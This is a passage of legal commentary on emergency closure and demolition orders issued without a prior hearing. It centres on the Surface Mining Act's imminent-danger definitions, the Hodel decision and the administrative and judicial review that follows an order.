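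The owner, Stephen Catanzaro, claimed there had been no emergency. His engineer examined photographs and saw "little or no buckling or sagging." Catanzaro also claimed the mayor had welcomed the demolition as "instant urban renewal."

The Second Circuit at first revived his case, then reheard it and ruled for the city. The court held that even if the building had been structurally sound, an official who has "competent evidence" from which to reasonably believe that there is an emergency may skip the hearing, unless the decision is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The visible damage was enough evidence. The mayor's alleged remark didn't change the result, because the decision to demolish was the commissioner's and there was no evidence that the mayor had influenced him.

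The Second Circuit reasoned mainly that officials who risk liability for every honest mistake will hesitate, and that people may get hurt while they do. That is a good practical argument, but the court presented its rule as required by *Hodel*, which is a stretch. The plaintiffs in *Hodel* were attacking the whole statute, so Marshall declined to ask whether a particular order was justified. The Second Circuit turned that limit on challenges to a statute into a rule of deference in lawsuits over individual orders.

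The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, adopted the same test nine years later. In October 2002 an inspector in Elsmere, Delaware, smelled mold at a complex of 39 apartment buildings. He and a state health official found mold, leaks and raw sewage in basements that had been sealed for years. The state's chief toxicologist thought spores were probably spreading to the occupied apartments upstairs. The town condemned 38 of the buildings within about a week. Nobody had taken air samples or inspected an occupied apartment to see whether the mold had spread.

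The trial judge thought this evidence was too weak to justify skipping a hearing. In the Third Circuit's *Elsmere Park Club, L.P. v. Town of Elsmere* (2008), the appeals judges were troubled by the same gaps but ruled for the town, because its inspector had relied on experts who warned of an immediate threat. They added that "perfection or near perfection is not the standard" when delay could seriously damage people's health. (The owner had also abandoned its appeal to the town's own board, so it could not complain that the later procedure was inadequate.)

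Some courts defer even more. The Sixth Circuit held in *Harris v. City of Akron* (1994) that when nobody challenges the emergency procedure itself, an official's mistake in using it is not a constitutional matter. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, has reached a similar position by different reasoning.

Its main case, *San Geronimo Caribe Project, Inc. v. Acevedo Vila*, began when Puerto Rico's governor suspended permits for a large construction project after a 2007 legal opinion that the land belonged to the public. The developer won its lawsuit over title to the land, and work resumed in 2008. In 2011, a First Circuit panel held that the developer had a valid due process claim but that the officials were immune from paying damages. The full court withdrew that opinion in December.

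In July 2012 the First Circuit held that the developer had no federal procedural due process claim, even though officials had used their emergency powers by mistake. The court relied on a line of cases that began with *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), in which prison staff had lost an inmate's hobby kit. A state can't hold a hearing before a loss it can't predict, so an adequate remedy afterwards is enough. The First Circuit treated the mistaken use of emergency powers the same way. An owner in that position must rely mainly on whatever remedies local law provides.

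The Third Circuit rejected this much deference in *Elsmere*, citing Marshall's remark that a pattern of abuse by an agency might be unconstitutional. Because that remark is about patterns, it offers only limited help to an owner challenging one order. But the Third Circuit's position still seems better. The only reason to postpone the hearing is the need to act quickly, and an official who knows there is no emergency has no such need.

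Some owners win under the test that the Second and Third Circuits share. In *South Allegheny Pittsburgh v. City of Pittsburgh*, a non-precedential decision, the Third Circuit revived a claim by the owner of an under-21 dance club, which the city had closed a few hours after it first opened. The owner alleged that the city had used its emergency powers without any evidence of an emergency.

A June 2026 ruling on the demolition of a vacant house in Buffalo shows how much timing can matter. The city had received at least seven complaints about vagrants and drugs at the house over four years, and in August 2019 somebody died there of an overdose. About a month later, the city tore the house down, citing drug use and the danger of collapse. A hearing was scheduled for three weeks after the demolition, and the official who ordered it testified that he would have waited if he had known about the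 hearing.

In *Levin, Vodka Properties LLC v. City of Buffalo et al* (2026), the trial judge ruled for the city without a trial, but the Second Circuit sent the due process claim back. Although the appeals court repeated the deferential test from *Catanzaro*, it found no evidence that the city had considered anything short of demolition, and the evidence about the building's condition conflicted. The city had mailed and posted proper notice, but that alone did not excuse it from holding a hearing first.

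The court also said that the existence of an emergency was a disputed fact for trial. This is hard to reconcile with *Catanzaro*, where the city won even assuming the building was sound. Perhaps the best reading of the two cases is that an official can be wrong about the danger but needs evidence that it is immediate. Middletown's commissioner acted within two hours of a crash, while Buffalo waited a month and then said it could not wait three more weeks.

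## How precisely the danger must be defined

Judge Williams barred immediate closure orders mainly because he thought the decision to close a mine depended too much on the inspector's opinion. In *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* (1980), he wrote that the definitions of danger "appear to be well designed" but leave the final decision to an individual inspector, who must rely on his own idea of the Act's purpose. His ban was to last until Congress corrected "the use of subjective criteria by OSM inspectors."

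Williams assumed that some inspectors would misuse their power. He wrote that they "do not necessarily have the lofty ideals and standards" that people with so much power ought to have, so a court should consider how to prevent abuse instead of trusting officials to be careful. This is a reasonable way to judge a power that one person can use on the spot, because a safeguard that works only when the inspector is conscientious does little to prevent abuse.

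But Williams never explained what objective criteria would look like. Congress could have used numbers, for example by requiring a mine to close whenever the water behind its dam came within three feet of the top. Every inspector would then get the same answer, but the rule would miss a dam that was failing from the inside while the water was low, and it would close some mines with sound dams after storms. It was also odd to wait for Congress to revise both definitions, because the one for environmental harm was in OSM's regulations and OSM could have tightened it without a new law.

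### What the inspector has to find

Section 701(8) of the Act defines an imminent danger to the public as any condition, practice or violation that is reasonably likely to do "substantial physical harm" to people outside the permit area before anyone can correct it. The permit area is the land covered by the company's mining permit. A danger only to miners inside that area, or only to property, doesn't count.

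Under the section, there is also a reasonable expectation of death or serious injury if a rational person, facing the same conditions, would refuse to be exposed to the danger during the repair. If repairing the leaking dam will take a week, the inspector has to decide whether a sensible person living in one of the houses below, who presumably knows what the inspector knows, would sleep there all week.

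This test is more objective than Williams's criticism suggests, because an unusually nervous inspector is supposed to set his own nerves aside. But it leaves unclear whether the difficulty of leaving matters. Someone with nowhere else to go might rationally stay below a dam that a visitor would run from. The better reading is probably that the difficulty doesn't matter, since otherwise people who can't afford a hotel would get less protection from the same dam.

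OSM's regulations define significant, imminent environmental harm to land, air or water, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the definition in a footnote. Environmental harm is any adverse impact on these resources, which include plants and animals. It is imminent if it is already happening or may reasonably be expected to happen before the end of the "reasonable abatement time" an inspector would allow in a notice of violation. It is significant if it is "appreciable and not immediately reparable."

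### Imminence depends on how long the repair takes

Under both definitions, the inspector compares how soon the harm might come with how long the repair would take, rather than with a fixed number of hours or days. Suppose a dam will probably hold for two weeks and then fail. The danger is already imminent if the repair would take a month, but not if the company can finish it in three days.

The definitions separate the cases where the public can safely wait for a repair from the cases where it can't, although people usually call a danger imminent when it is close. This distinction matters because the inspector's other option, a notice of violation, usually lets the company keep mining while it makes the repair. A company doesn't gain by making the repair slowly, because one that misses the deadline in its notice gets a cessation order anyway.

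When the Supreme Court ruled, environmental harm such as damage to a stream could be almost three months away and still count as imminent, if the repair reasonably needed that long. An inspector could allow up to 90 days for a repair. Coal companies had argued that inspectors could allow more time for good cause, but the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., agreed with OSM in *In re Surface Mining Regulation Litigation* (1978) that 90 days was the limit.

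Peabody, one of the coal companies in the Washington case, argued that OSM's definitions broadened the Act instead of interpreting it. The Washington court rejected the argument in a one-sentence footnote. Peabody had a point, at least about ordinary English, because few people would call something three months away imminent.

Using repair time creates a more serious problem. The government may skip the hearing because it can't wait for one, but the inspector compares the danger with the time needed for a repair, not a hearing. If mud will reach a stream in 60 days and the repair will take 70, the harm is imminent under OSM's definition, even though a judge could easily hear both sides before any mud arrived. The Washington court assumed that an imminent harm always calls for very prompt action. The Supreme Court didn't discuss the difference between repair time and hearing time.

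The best defense of the definitions is that inspectors can rarely predict the date of a failure. Harm they expect within 60 days might come tomorrow. This defense works well for a dam that could burst in the next storm, but poorly for a slow process that engineers can predict fairly well.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the dam above the houses has a slow leak that the company can repair in a day. If the water is clear and the flow is steady, the inspector may expect the dam to hold for weeks. Nobody is likely to get hurt within the day, so if the leak breaks a rule, a notice of violation with a one-day deadline would be enough. But if the water is muddy and the flow is increasing, the leak may be eroding the dam from the inside. A sensible person wouldn't sleep below it for even one night, so the inspector must issue a cessation order even though the repair would take only a day.

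The inspector would also have to look at the stream. If black water is already running into it, the environmental harm is imminent because it has begun. Fixing the leak in a day wouldn't make that harm insignificant unless the company could also repair the damage to the stream immediately.

A dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given year is a harder case for an inspector. If the risk is the same every day and the repair takes 30 days, the chance of failure during the repair is about 1/1,000 × 30/365, or one in 12,000. For a 90-day repair it is about one in 4,000. Hardly anyone would say that an event with those odds can "reasonably be expected," so this probably isn't an imminent danger. The rational-person test makes the answer less certain, because sensible people sometimes refuse a small chance of death when they get nothing in return. But they also accept small risks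 of death, such as when they drive to work, and the Act has no figure for how much risk is too much.

The number of people below the dam makes this case even harder. The imaginary resident considers only his own risk, which is the same whether the dam is above one cabin or a town. Yet a failure that kills 124 people, the Supreme Court's figure for Buffalo Creek, is a much greater public danger than one that kills one person. Congress wanted above all to prevent disasters of that size. An inspector could therefore reasonably take the number of people at risk into account, but section 701(8) doesn't clearly require it. The same difficulty would arise with an AI system that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe but could kill a very large number of people if it did.

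The risk is rarely the same every day. A dam with a very small average risk may be close to failing after three weeks of heavy rain. The inspector should then use the risk during this repair, not the average for the year.

Suppose that acid from a mine is killing fish in a stream, but the stream will recover by next spring. The harm is imminent because it is already happening, and dead fish are surely an appreciable harm. The damage is reversible, but it still meets OSM's definition because it is not *immediately* reparable. The inspector would have to stop at least the part of the mine that was producing the acid.

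A notice of violation would be enough only if the company could repair the stream immediately, perhaps by removing a little mud before it spread. The definition doesn't say how quickly a repair must be made to count as "immediately," and "appreciable" can cover fairly minor damage. A company could therefore face a closure over such damage if the stream would take some months to recover. The environmental definition is reasonably precise about when the harm must come, but much less precise about how severe it must be.

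### The looser wording that courts had accepted

Marshall answered Williams by comparing these definitions with the standards in other laws that let officials act before a hearing. He wrote that the mining standards were, if anything, more specific. In *Ewing*, the vitamin case, officials could seize a product that was "dangerous to health" or whose labeling misled buyers in a way that harmed them. In *Fahey*, regulators could take over a savings and loan association if its management was "unsafe or unfit" or if the association was "in imminent danger of becoming impaired."

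The vaguest wording came from *Air East, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1975), in which the Third Circuit had allowed the government to take away an air taxi company's certification before a hearing. The standard was an air safety "emergency requiring immediate action," which is nearly circular because it lets officials act immediately whenever they need to.

Marshall was right about the comparison. Section 701(8) explains how soon the harm must come, which none of these laws did in the passages he quoted. It also specifies who must be in danger and what kind of harm they must face.

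However, this comparison does not show that the definition is precise enough, because a definition can be clearer than the one in *Air East* and still leave an inspector too much freedom. The earlier courts also had not always examined the wording closely. The Washington court made a similar comparison in 1978 that included *Sink v. Morton*, the Fourth Circuit's earlier decision on mine closures, but it admitted in a footnote that the judges in *Sink* had not expressly considered whether the standard was specific enough.

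Precise wording matters partly because it restricts the inspector. An inspector who could close any "unsafe" mine could act on a vague worry or a grudge against the owner. Section 701(8) requires him to identify people outside the mine who could get hurt, and to estimate how soon that could happen and how long the repair would take.

Precise wording also helps whoever reviews the order later. Suppose the inspector thought a repair would take three weeks, but the company's engineer shows that a crew could have finished it in an afternoon. A judge can then correct a specific mistake. If the law required only that the mine be "unsafe," the judge would have two opinions about safety and no obvious way to choose between them.

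The Washington court linked this to *Fuentes v. Shevin*, which had described earlier emergency seizures as made under a "narrowly drawn statute." The court found the mining standards specific enough to "strictly control" officials' actions and reduce the risk of mistakes. Marshall reached the same conclusion in very similar words, but left out "strictly."

He also didn't say how vague a law could be before it failed. The Supreme Court held only that these definitions were specific enough, so *Hodel* doesn't require every emergency law to have a definition as detailed as section 701(8). A government defending looser wording could still rely on *Ewing* or *Air East*, but it couldn't claim that the Court approved such wording in *Hodel*. A company could fairly reply that the mining orders survived partly because Congress and OSM had defined the danger more carefully.

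### How other judges had ruled

Before the Supreme Court ruled, at least three other federal trial courts had considered due process challenges to the Act's enforcement provisions. None agreed with Williams that the criteria for closing a mine were too subjective.

The coal companies in the Washington case had complained, in almost the same terms as Williams, that the standards were "too vague, subjective, and broad." The court rejected the complaint in 1978, but inspectors had barely begun to use the power, so the judge could consider little beyond the standards' wording.

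In the Tennessee case *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), Judge Taylor remarked that danger to the public had "a very specific definition," but he did not say the same about environmental harm. He also distinguished *Fuentes* because the officials in that case physically took people's property, whereas OSM only ordered operators to stop. That distinction isn't very convincing, since an idle mine can lose as much money as a seized one. The plaintiffs alleged that inspectors had behaved capriciously, but Taylor thought their case so weak in law that he dismissed it without hearing more evidence. His ruling therefore supports the definitions as written but isn't evidence of how well inspectors applied them.

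In *Star Coal Company v. Andrus* (1980), Judge Vietor in Iowa heard much more evidence, over seven days of hearings. He refused to suspend the Act as a whole because the company had not shown that it would probably win. But he blocked a rule that made companies pay a penalty into escrow before they could contest it. He also blocked a violation notice issued to Star Coal for failing to prepare a reclamation plan, because the company's permit didn't require one.

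The Iowa ruling is fairly weak support for the definitions because it was preliminary, and the parts that went against the government concerned penalties and paperwork. The Supreme Court later set aside the judgment in *Watt v. Star Coal Co.* (1981) and told the Iowa court to reconsider it in light of *Hodel*. (A trial court in Indiana had also struck down parts of the Act, in a suit that the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) describes as focusing largely on the rules for prime farmland.)

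An unsigned student note in the *Indiana Law Review*, *The Constitutionality of the Federal Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act* (1980), agreed with Williams that the definition of danger was so broad that inspectors essentially had to rely on their own judgment. It also criticized the Washington court for using the *Fuentes* test, which doesn't require a judge to weigh what the company stands to lose.

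The same note records that the Fourth Circuit had already reversed Williams's temporary injunction of February 1979. It reversed because he had applied the wrong test for granting an injunction, so the decision didn't settle whether the criteria were too subjective.

### The definitions at real mines

Williams's best argument was that the definitions had failed in practice, but he had little evidence for it. He counted 35 cessation orders by federal inspectors in his ruling on the temporary injunction, *Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, Inc. v. Andrus* (1979), but his final opinion describes only four immediate orders. Three were for alleged environmental harm, which an administrative law judge largely overturned, and the fourth concerned a dam.

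On 23 October 1978, the day the Virginia companies filed their suit, an OSM inspector shut down the Pittston Coal Company's Moss No. 3 plant, which prepared coal for sale. He claimed that a dam holding back coal slurry, a mixture of water and fine waste, was an imminent hazard to the public. He may have been nervous because a division of Pittston had owned the dam at Buffalo Creek. Five hundred men were out of work for two days. Then the inspector came back and, according to Williams, admitted that he had no valid reason for the order.

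If that account is right, the definition was probably not to blame. An inspector without a valid reason had no basis for expecting the dam to hurt anyone before the company could repair it, so he misapplied section 701(8). A different definition might not have stopped him. He might have noticed that he had no valid reason if he had been required to write down when he expected the dam to fail and how long he thought the repair would take.

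The overturned environmental orders are somewhat better evidence for Williams, because inspectors issued them under the looser definition. But he reported only that the inspectors had issued them improperly. The administrative law judge might have found no harm, a harm the company could repair immediately, or one too far off to count as imminent. Only some of those findings would suggest a problem with the definition.

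*Claypool*, the appeals board's 1980 ruling on mining without a permit, is probably the best evidence that the wording could restrain OSM. OSM lost and had to change its rules before it could close a mine merely for lacking a permit. A looser standard, such as "unsafe operation," might well have covered a mine that had never gone through the permit process.

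## The review that follows the order

The U.S. Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close mines without a hearing first, partly because companies get "prompt and adequate" hearings afterwards. How well these hearings protect companies depends on how soon someone other than the inspector can reopen a mine and on what the company has to prove.

A company can ask for temporary relief, an informal hearing near the mine, and a formal hearing before an Interior Department judge, and it can eventually go to federal court. The mine normally stays closed throughout, because under sections 525 and 526 of the Act, neither an application for formal review nor a lawsuit suspends the order by itself.

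### Temporary relief

Section 525(c) lets the Secretary suspend a cessation order, but in practice an administrative law judge in the Interior Department's Office of Hearings and Appeals decides. The judge works for the same department as the inspector, but OSM must argue its case as a party. Temporary relief lasts only while a formal review is pending, so the company must also apply for the review.

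The judge may grant relief only if all of these conditions hold:

- There has been a hearing on the request in the area of the mine, with all parties given a chance to speak.
- The company has shown a "substantial likelihood" that it will win the formal review.
- Relief will not adversely affect public health or safety, or cause significant, imminent harm to land, air or water.

Even then, the judge can deny relief or attach conditions to it. The company's losses are not on the list, so the prospect of bankruptcy alone is not a reason to reopen a mine.

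According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1979), Judge Williams had instead based his temporary injunction of February 1979 on the irreparable injury to the companies and the government's failure to show that an injunction would hurt the public. The Fourth Circuit reversed him, starting from section 526(c), which sets almost the same conditions for courts as section 525(c) sets for the Secretary (Environmental Law Reporter, 1979). It thought the policy behind those conditions mattered even when a company was challenging the whole Act.

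The Act requires a ruling within five days of the request. The department's hearing rules, in the eCFR's *Specific Rules Applicable to Hearings and Appeals Concerning Surface Coal Mining*, allow five *working* days, so a request that arrives on a Friday may not get a ruling until the next Friday. The five days begin only when both the hearings office and the department's regional lawyers have the application. The judge must rule immediately after the hearing or within 24 hours of its end.

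If the judge refuses relief, the company can either appeal to the Interior Board of Land Appeals (the department's own appeals board) or go to a federal district court. If the judge grants relief, OSM can appeal to the Board.

### Whether the company must disprove the danger

The surest way for a company to get temporary relief from an order about a leaking dam is to show that the dam is sound, because that evidence shows both that the company is likely to win the formal review and that reopening is safe.

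A company that admits the dam is dangerous can still succeed if the order covers too much. Suppose the inspector closed the entire operation, including digging on a hillside that sends no waste to the dam. OSM wrote in 1979 that inspectors should not close more of an operation than they judge necessary. The company could probably get the hillside reopened without proving anything about the dam, because digging there wouldn't add to the danger for people below the dam.

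A purely legal objection is much less promising. The company might show that the order doesn't describe the problem clearly enough, and therefore be very likely to win the formal review. But if the dam really is about to fail and the halted work adds to the danger, the judge can't suspend the order, and the company stays closed until the final decision.

Legal objections to cessation orders sometimes succeed. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Jaward Corp. v. Watt* (1983) describes how a federal court in western Virginia temporarily barred such orders against certain small mines because the regulations interpreting the Act's exception for mines under two acres were probably invalid. Being right about the exception was not enough, because the court also had to consider the other conditions for relief.

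The hardest case is a disagreement between engineers. An inspector can close a mine if harm can "reasonably be expected," but the judge can suspend the order only if relief "will not" adversely affect public safety. If the judge thinks the company's engineer is probably right but still sees some chance that the dam will fail, the mine stays closed under a literal reading of the Act. In its application, the company must make "a showing" that it is likely to win but needs only "a statement" that reopening would be safe, though the judge must still be satisfied about safety before granting relief.

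So a company doesn't always have to disprove the danger, but it must at least separate the work it wants to resume from the danger. This is a sensible rule for a dam above houses, where a wrong decision to reopen could kill people. It is harsher when the inspector expects only environmental harm and the company could be bankrupt within weeks. (If the company can remove the danger quickly, it will usually do better to fix the problem and ask the inspector to lift the order.)

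### The informal hearing near the mine

An OSM representative, not a judge, conducts the informal hearing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who attends, including the person whose complaint led to the order, can offer arguments or information. The rules don't set a standard of proof for the company to meet. OSM must affirm, change or cancel the order in writing within five days of the close of the hearing.

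The hearing has to be at the mine or close enough for people to view the mine during the hearing, and OSM's nearest office usually qualifies. The OSM representative decides whether a visit would help. A visit probably would help for a leaking dam, because a photograph taken on the day of the order can't show whether the seepage has grown since then.

Congress gave OSM a strong reason to hold this hearing. Under section 521(a)(5), in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, an order that stops mining expires after 30 days unless OSM holds the hearing. The Act contains no exception for a danger that still exists on day 30, so an inspector who found the dam still leaking would presumably have to issue a new order. An order that required repairs without stopping mining would not expire in this way.

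OSM's rules weaken this protection for a company that doesn't request a hearing. Within five days of serving the order, OSM can deliver or mail a written warning that the company will lose the hearing unless it asks for one within 30 days. If the company doesn't ask, OSM treats the hearing as waived, and the closure no longer expires after 30 days.

A company that asks for the hearing late also gives OSM more time to hold it. If the request arrives after day 21, the rules treat the company as having agreed to postpone the hearing deadline by one day for each day after day 21. For example, a request on day 25 moves the deadline from day 30 to day 34.

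The informal hearing makes OSM look at the mine again within about a month and gives the company a chance to explain what the inspector missed. Its main weakness is that OSM is reviewing its own order. A company can still seek formal review whether it attends the informal hearing or waives it.

### Formal review

The formal hearing is much closer to a trial. An administrative law judge hears witnesses and must give reasons for the decision, and the losing side can appeal to the Interior Board of Land Appeals. OSM goes first and has to present enough evidence to support the order if the company offered none in response. The company then has to persuade the judge that the order was wrong, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

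This burden matters more than it would if the hearing came first, because the company has already lost production and must now prove that the government should not have caused the loss. The usual defense of this burden is that the company knows its own mine best. That is often true of how a dam was built, but less true of how much water was coming through it when the inspector visited.

People other than the company can also apply for formal review if the order, or a decision to change or end it, may harm their interests. If an inspector lifted the order on the dam too soon, a family living below it could challenge that decision.

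The Act requires a written decision on a cessation order within 30 days of the application for review, unless the company has obtained temporary relief. The department's rules don't count weekends or holidays here either, so the 30 days take at least six weeks. The judge must rule within the first 15 days, and the rest are for an appeal to the Board.

To get this schedule, the company must notify the department's lawyers within 15 days of receiving the order and apply within 30. The application must list every witness, summarize their testimony in detail, and include copies of the exhibits. A company that asks for a delay gives up the 30-day decision, and one that leaves out the required details may lose it too. The department then has 120 days from the application to decide. A large company with lawyers on staff can probably manage this, but it is a lot to ask of a five-man strip mine that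 has just stopped earning money.

### A timeline from the day of the order

The timeline below assumes that an inspector serves an immediate cessation order on a Monday, that there are no public holidays, and that the company files complete applications for temporary relief and expedited formal review the next day. The decision deadlines on days 16 and 43 apply only if the company doesn't get temporary relief.

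| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspector serves the order and the mining it covers stops. |
| 1 | The company applies for temporary relief and formal review. |
| 5 | Last day for OSM to deliver or mail its warning that the company will lose the informal hearing unless it asks for one. |
| 8 | Ruling due on temporary relief, five working days after the application. |
| 15 | Last day to tell the department's lawyers about a planned application for expedited formal review. |
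| 16 | The administrative law judge's decision is due in the formal review. |
| 21 | From now on, a request for an informal hearing can postpone the deadline for holding it. |
| 30 | The order expires unless OSM has held the informal hearing, or the company has waived it or agreed to a later date. This is also the last day to apply for formal review. |
| 35 | OSM's ruling is due if the informal hearing closed on day 30. |
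| 43 | The Board's decision is due if either side appealed. |

A company that files everything at once can therefore get a ruling from an administrative law judge in about a week. If it waits until day 30 to apply for expedited review, the final decision isn't due until day 72.

The rules are unclear about the days just after day 30. A company that receives OSM's warning on day 5 seems to have until day 35 to request the informal hearing. But if it hasn't asked by day 30, it has neither waived the hearing nor agreed to postpone it, so the order has arguably expired. OSM's interim-phase rule, *Informal public hearing* in the eCFR, appears to count the company's 30 days from the original order, which mostly avoids the problem. It also gives OSM five *business* days to rule after the hearing.

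### Going to court

A company normally has to finish the relevant administrative review before it can go to court. But it can challenge a refusal of temporary relief directly in the federal district court for the area where the mine is located. In *Clinchfield Coal Co. v. Hodel* (W.D. Va. 1985), for example, a coal company asked the court to review an administrative law judge's refusal.

The court can suspend the order only after hearing all the parties, and the company must again show that it will probably win and that the suspension won't endanger the public or the environment.

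When the court reviews a final decision after a formal hearing, it looks only at the evidence already before the department. It must accept the department's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the judge would have decided differently. The administrative hearing is therefore usually the company's only real chance to prove that the dam was safe.

### Twenty-four hours or five days

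Williams thought five days was too long to wait for a ruling on temporary relief. He held that even if Congress gave inspectors better criteria, the Secretary would still have to answer a request for relief from an immediate cessation order within 24 hours. The Supreme Court restored the five-day limit.

Marshall first pointed out that five days was a maximum, and that nothing in the record showed the Secretary had failed, or would fail, to respond sooner. This is a good answer to a facial challenge, but it is less reassuring to a company, which can't make the Secretary respond before the deadline.

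He also found no proof that the five-day period had hurt any of the companies in a particular case, or that it was generally unreasonable. Companies could lose money in that time. The two-day closure of Pittston's Moss No. 3 plant was costly, but it ended when the inspector came back, so it doesn't show that a slow response to a request for relief harmed anyone.

Marshall's final reason was that nobody had introduced evidence that a faster reply was administratively feasible. This is his weakest reason, since the government knew far more than the coal companies about how quickly its judges could travel to a mine and hold a hearing. Still, the Act requires a hearing near the mine before anyone can grant relief, and both sides need time to bring witnesses. A judge who had to rule within 24 hours, with little evidence about whether the dam would hold, might refuse relief, so the shorter deadline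 could leave some companies worse off.

Marshall concluded that Williams had replaced Congress's scheme with "a judicial policy preference." But he rejected the 24-hour limit for lack of proof from the companies, so the ruling doesn't establish that five days is always soon enough. A company that could show that the wait caused serious harm and could practically be shortened would have a stronger case than the Virginia plaintiffs did.

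### How late the hearing can be

One passage in the opinion seems to allow much longer delays. Marshall quoted it from *Ewing*, the 1950 vitamin case, to answer Williams's worry that inspectors would abuse their power. Under it, officials may use their discretion before a court looks into the matter, and "where only property rights are concerned," the owner need only get a hearing and a judicial determination "at some stage."

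The phrase "at some stage" supports postponing the hearing until after the closure, but *Hodel* is poor authority for postponing it indefinitely. Read literally, the phrase could mean five years later, long after a small mine had gone bankrupt. But in the next sentence Marshall said that mine operators get *prompt* hearings, and the Act he was upholding had deadlines of five and 30 days.

The sentence also covers only property, so an order that took away someone's personal liberty would need another justification. A government could in principle repay the money an owner loses when a mine is closed, but it can't give back a month in jail. The sentence also requires a judicial determination in addition to a hearing, so an agency that reviewed its own orders without letting a court examine them could not rely on it. The Surface Mining Act provides for judicial review, though the courts defer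 heavily to the department's findings.

A later case shows how a company can lose the benefit of the five-day deadline. In July 1984 a federal inspector noticed a landslide beside a road where the Mullins Coal Company hauled coal in Buchanan County, Virginia. The state didn't act, so in October the inspector issued a notice of violation that gave the company 30 days to fix the slide. On 4 December he found that Mullins had done nothing and ordered it to stop hauling coal on the road.

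A week later Mullins sued in federal court and, on the same day, mailed the department a request for temporary relief. The department received it on 17 December. The trial judge, in *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), noted on 3 January that the department had still not answered. He concluded that the Secretary had either ignored the request or refused it, and he blocked the order on 4 January. An administrative law judge denied temporary relief the same day, 18 days after the department received the request.

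The Fourth Circuit sided with the government in March. *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, holds that a company must use the department's review before going to court, as the Sixth Circuit had already decided. The court also held that Mullins had given up its right to an answer within five days because it hadn't telephoned OSM's field office, explained why it was likely to win, or stated whether it wanted the five-day ruling. The judges recognized that even a 30-day closure could be "immensely harmful," but thought Congress had already struck the balance by combining agency review with short deadlines.

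The decision is reasonable on its facts, since a judge can't rule quickly on an application that lacks an explanation. Mullins also had two months' warning before the order, unlike a company that an inspector closes without notice. But the ruling makes the five-day deadline a weaker guarantee than it appears in Marshall's opinion, because a frightened operator who writes to the department without a lawyer could easily make the same mistakes.

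The Fourth Circuit was interpreting the Act and its regulations, so it didn't decide how long a delay the Constitution would allow. It also didn't have to decide what happens when a company files everything correctly and the department still misses the deadline. In that case, the company would have a good argument for going straight to court, since the Fourth Circuit required companies to use the department's review largely because Congress had made that review fast.

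## Mistaken orders, abuse and the questions left open

OSM inspectors closed the Paramount Mining Corporation's mine by issuing three immediate cessation orders for "significant imminent environmental harm." An administrative law judge held hearings within twelve days and set aside most of what the orders contained because OSM had issued them improperly, but the company still lost about $175,000.

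While the mine stood idle, heavy rain filled its pits with thirty feet of water. Paramount lost 5,000 tons of coal worth $160,000 and spent another $15,000 on engineers and lawyers.

Judge Williams made these orders his first example of abuse. He described the alleged harm only in the general words of the Act, and he didn't give the exact length of the closure or consider whether the company could have saved the coal by pumping out the pits.

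### What a reversal can repair

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Marshall drew the opposite conclusion from the same orders. He wrote that the reversals showed "the efficacy of the review procedures" and did not undermine the Act's criteria. He added that mistakes occur in every regulatory program, including those that let officials act before a hearing.

He was right that the reversals reflect well on the review. The judge worked for the same department as the inspectors and still ruled against them three times. If the department's judges had upheld every order, a company might reasonably have suspected that they approved whatever OSM did.

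But finding a mistake doesn't undo the damage. By the time the ruling allowed Paramount to mine again, its pits had flooded and it had lost coal. Review after an order can shorten a mistaken closure but can't prevent one, except perhaps by making inspectors more careful next time.

Marshall's argument is also hard for a company to answer, because either result would have helped the government. If the judge had upheld the three orders, the government could have cited them as proof that its inspectors were accurate. The judge overturned them, and the Court treated the reversals as proof that the review was effective. The reversals alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the whole system was fair.

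A better defense of the Act is that inspectors can't act quickly without sometimes closing a mine by mistake. When an inspector thinks a dam above houses is about to fail, a loss of $175,000 is small compared with the deaths that a delay might cause. The defense is weaker for orders like Paramount's, where the inspectors alleged only environmental harm. It also doesn't explain why the company should bear the whole loss from a mistake made for the public's benefit.

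### A pattern of abuse

Marshall left one way to attack the orders more broadly. In footnote 46 he wrote that "a different case might be presented" if a review of an agency's record showed "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action." He thought three overturned orders were "far from sufficient" to show such a pattern.

Marshall wrote in the footnote only that a pattern of bad orders might change the result. He didn't say how many bad orders would make a pattern or what a court should do about one. A judge could perhaps require a supervisor to approve each order, which would restrain the inspectors without striking down the Act.

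The obvious evidence would be the share of orders that reviewers overturn. If Paramount's three overturned orders were among the 35 that Williams had counted by early 1979, reviewers had overturned at least three, or about 9 percent. But the 35 may include orders for missed deadlines, which need no finding of danger, so the share of immediate orders overturned could have been much higher.

Reversals are also an unreliable count of mistakes. No judge had to overturn the order at Pittston's Moss No. 3 plant, for instance, because the inspector himself admitted it was unjustified. A company whose mine reopens within days may decide an appeal isn't worth the legal fees. But companies probably appeal the weakest orders most often, so the reversal rate among appealed orders would exaggerate how often inspectors were wrong. Anyone trying to prove a pattern would need the agency's full list of orders,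 including those it withdrew.

Even a high error rate might not be enough, because Marshall wrote of abuse and arbitrary action, not just error. Inspectors who must act on a muddy leak and a bad forecast will sometimes close sound dams in good faith. The agency would look much more arbitrary if its inspectors kept closing mines for a reason that the department's judges had already rejected. When OSM lost *Claypool*, the case about mining without a permit, it instead took public comments and changed its rule.

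A company could also compare OSM's treatment of its mine with the agency's treatment of similar mines. Suppose OSM closed the mines whose owners had complained about the agency and gave the others only a notice of violation for the same problem. A few well-documented cases like that might be stronger evidence of abuse than dozens of ordinary reversals. The admission at Moss No. 3 is good evidence about one order, but Williams had no comparable evidence about the agency as a whole.

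### The Virginia injunctions of 1983

A company that can't prove a pattern of abuse can still challenge the order against its own mine. Virginia operators soon returned to court over cessation orders, this time to dispute which mines the Act covered.

The Act exempted mines that affected less than two acres, and in 1982 Virginia passed its own law for small mines. OSM and Virginia measured the two acres differently. For example, OSM counted the land above underground workings, and according to the Secretary, Virginia did not. They also disagreed about haul roads and about how to treat several operations together. A mine could therefore be exempt under Virginia's law while OSM considered it subject to the Act, and OSM ordered some of these mines to stop.

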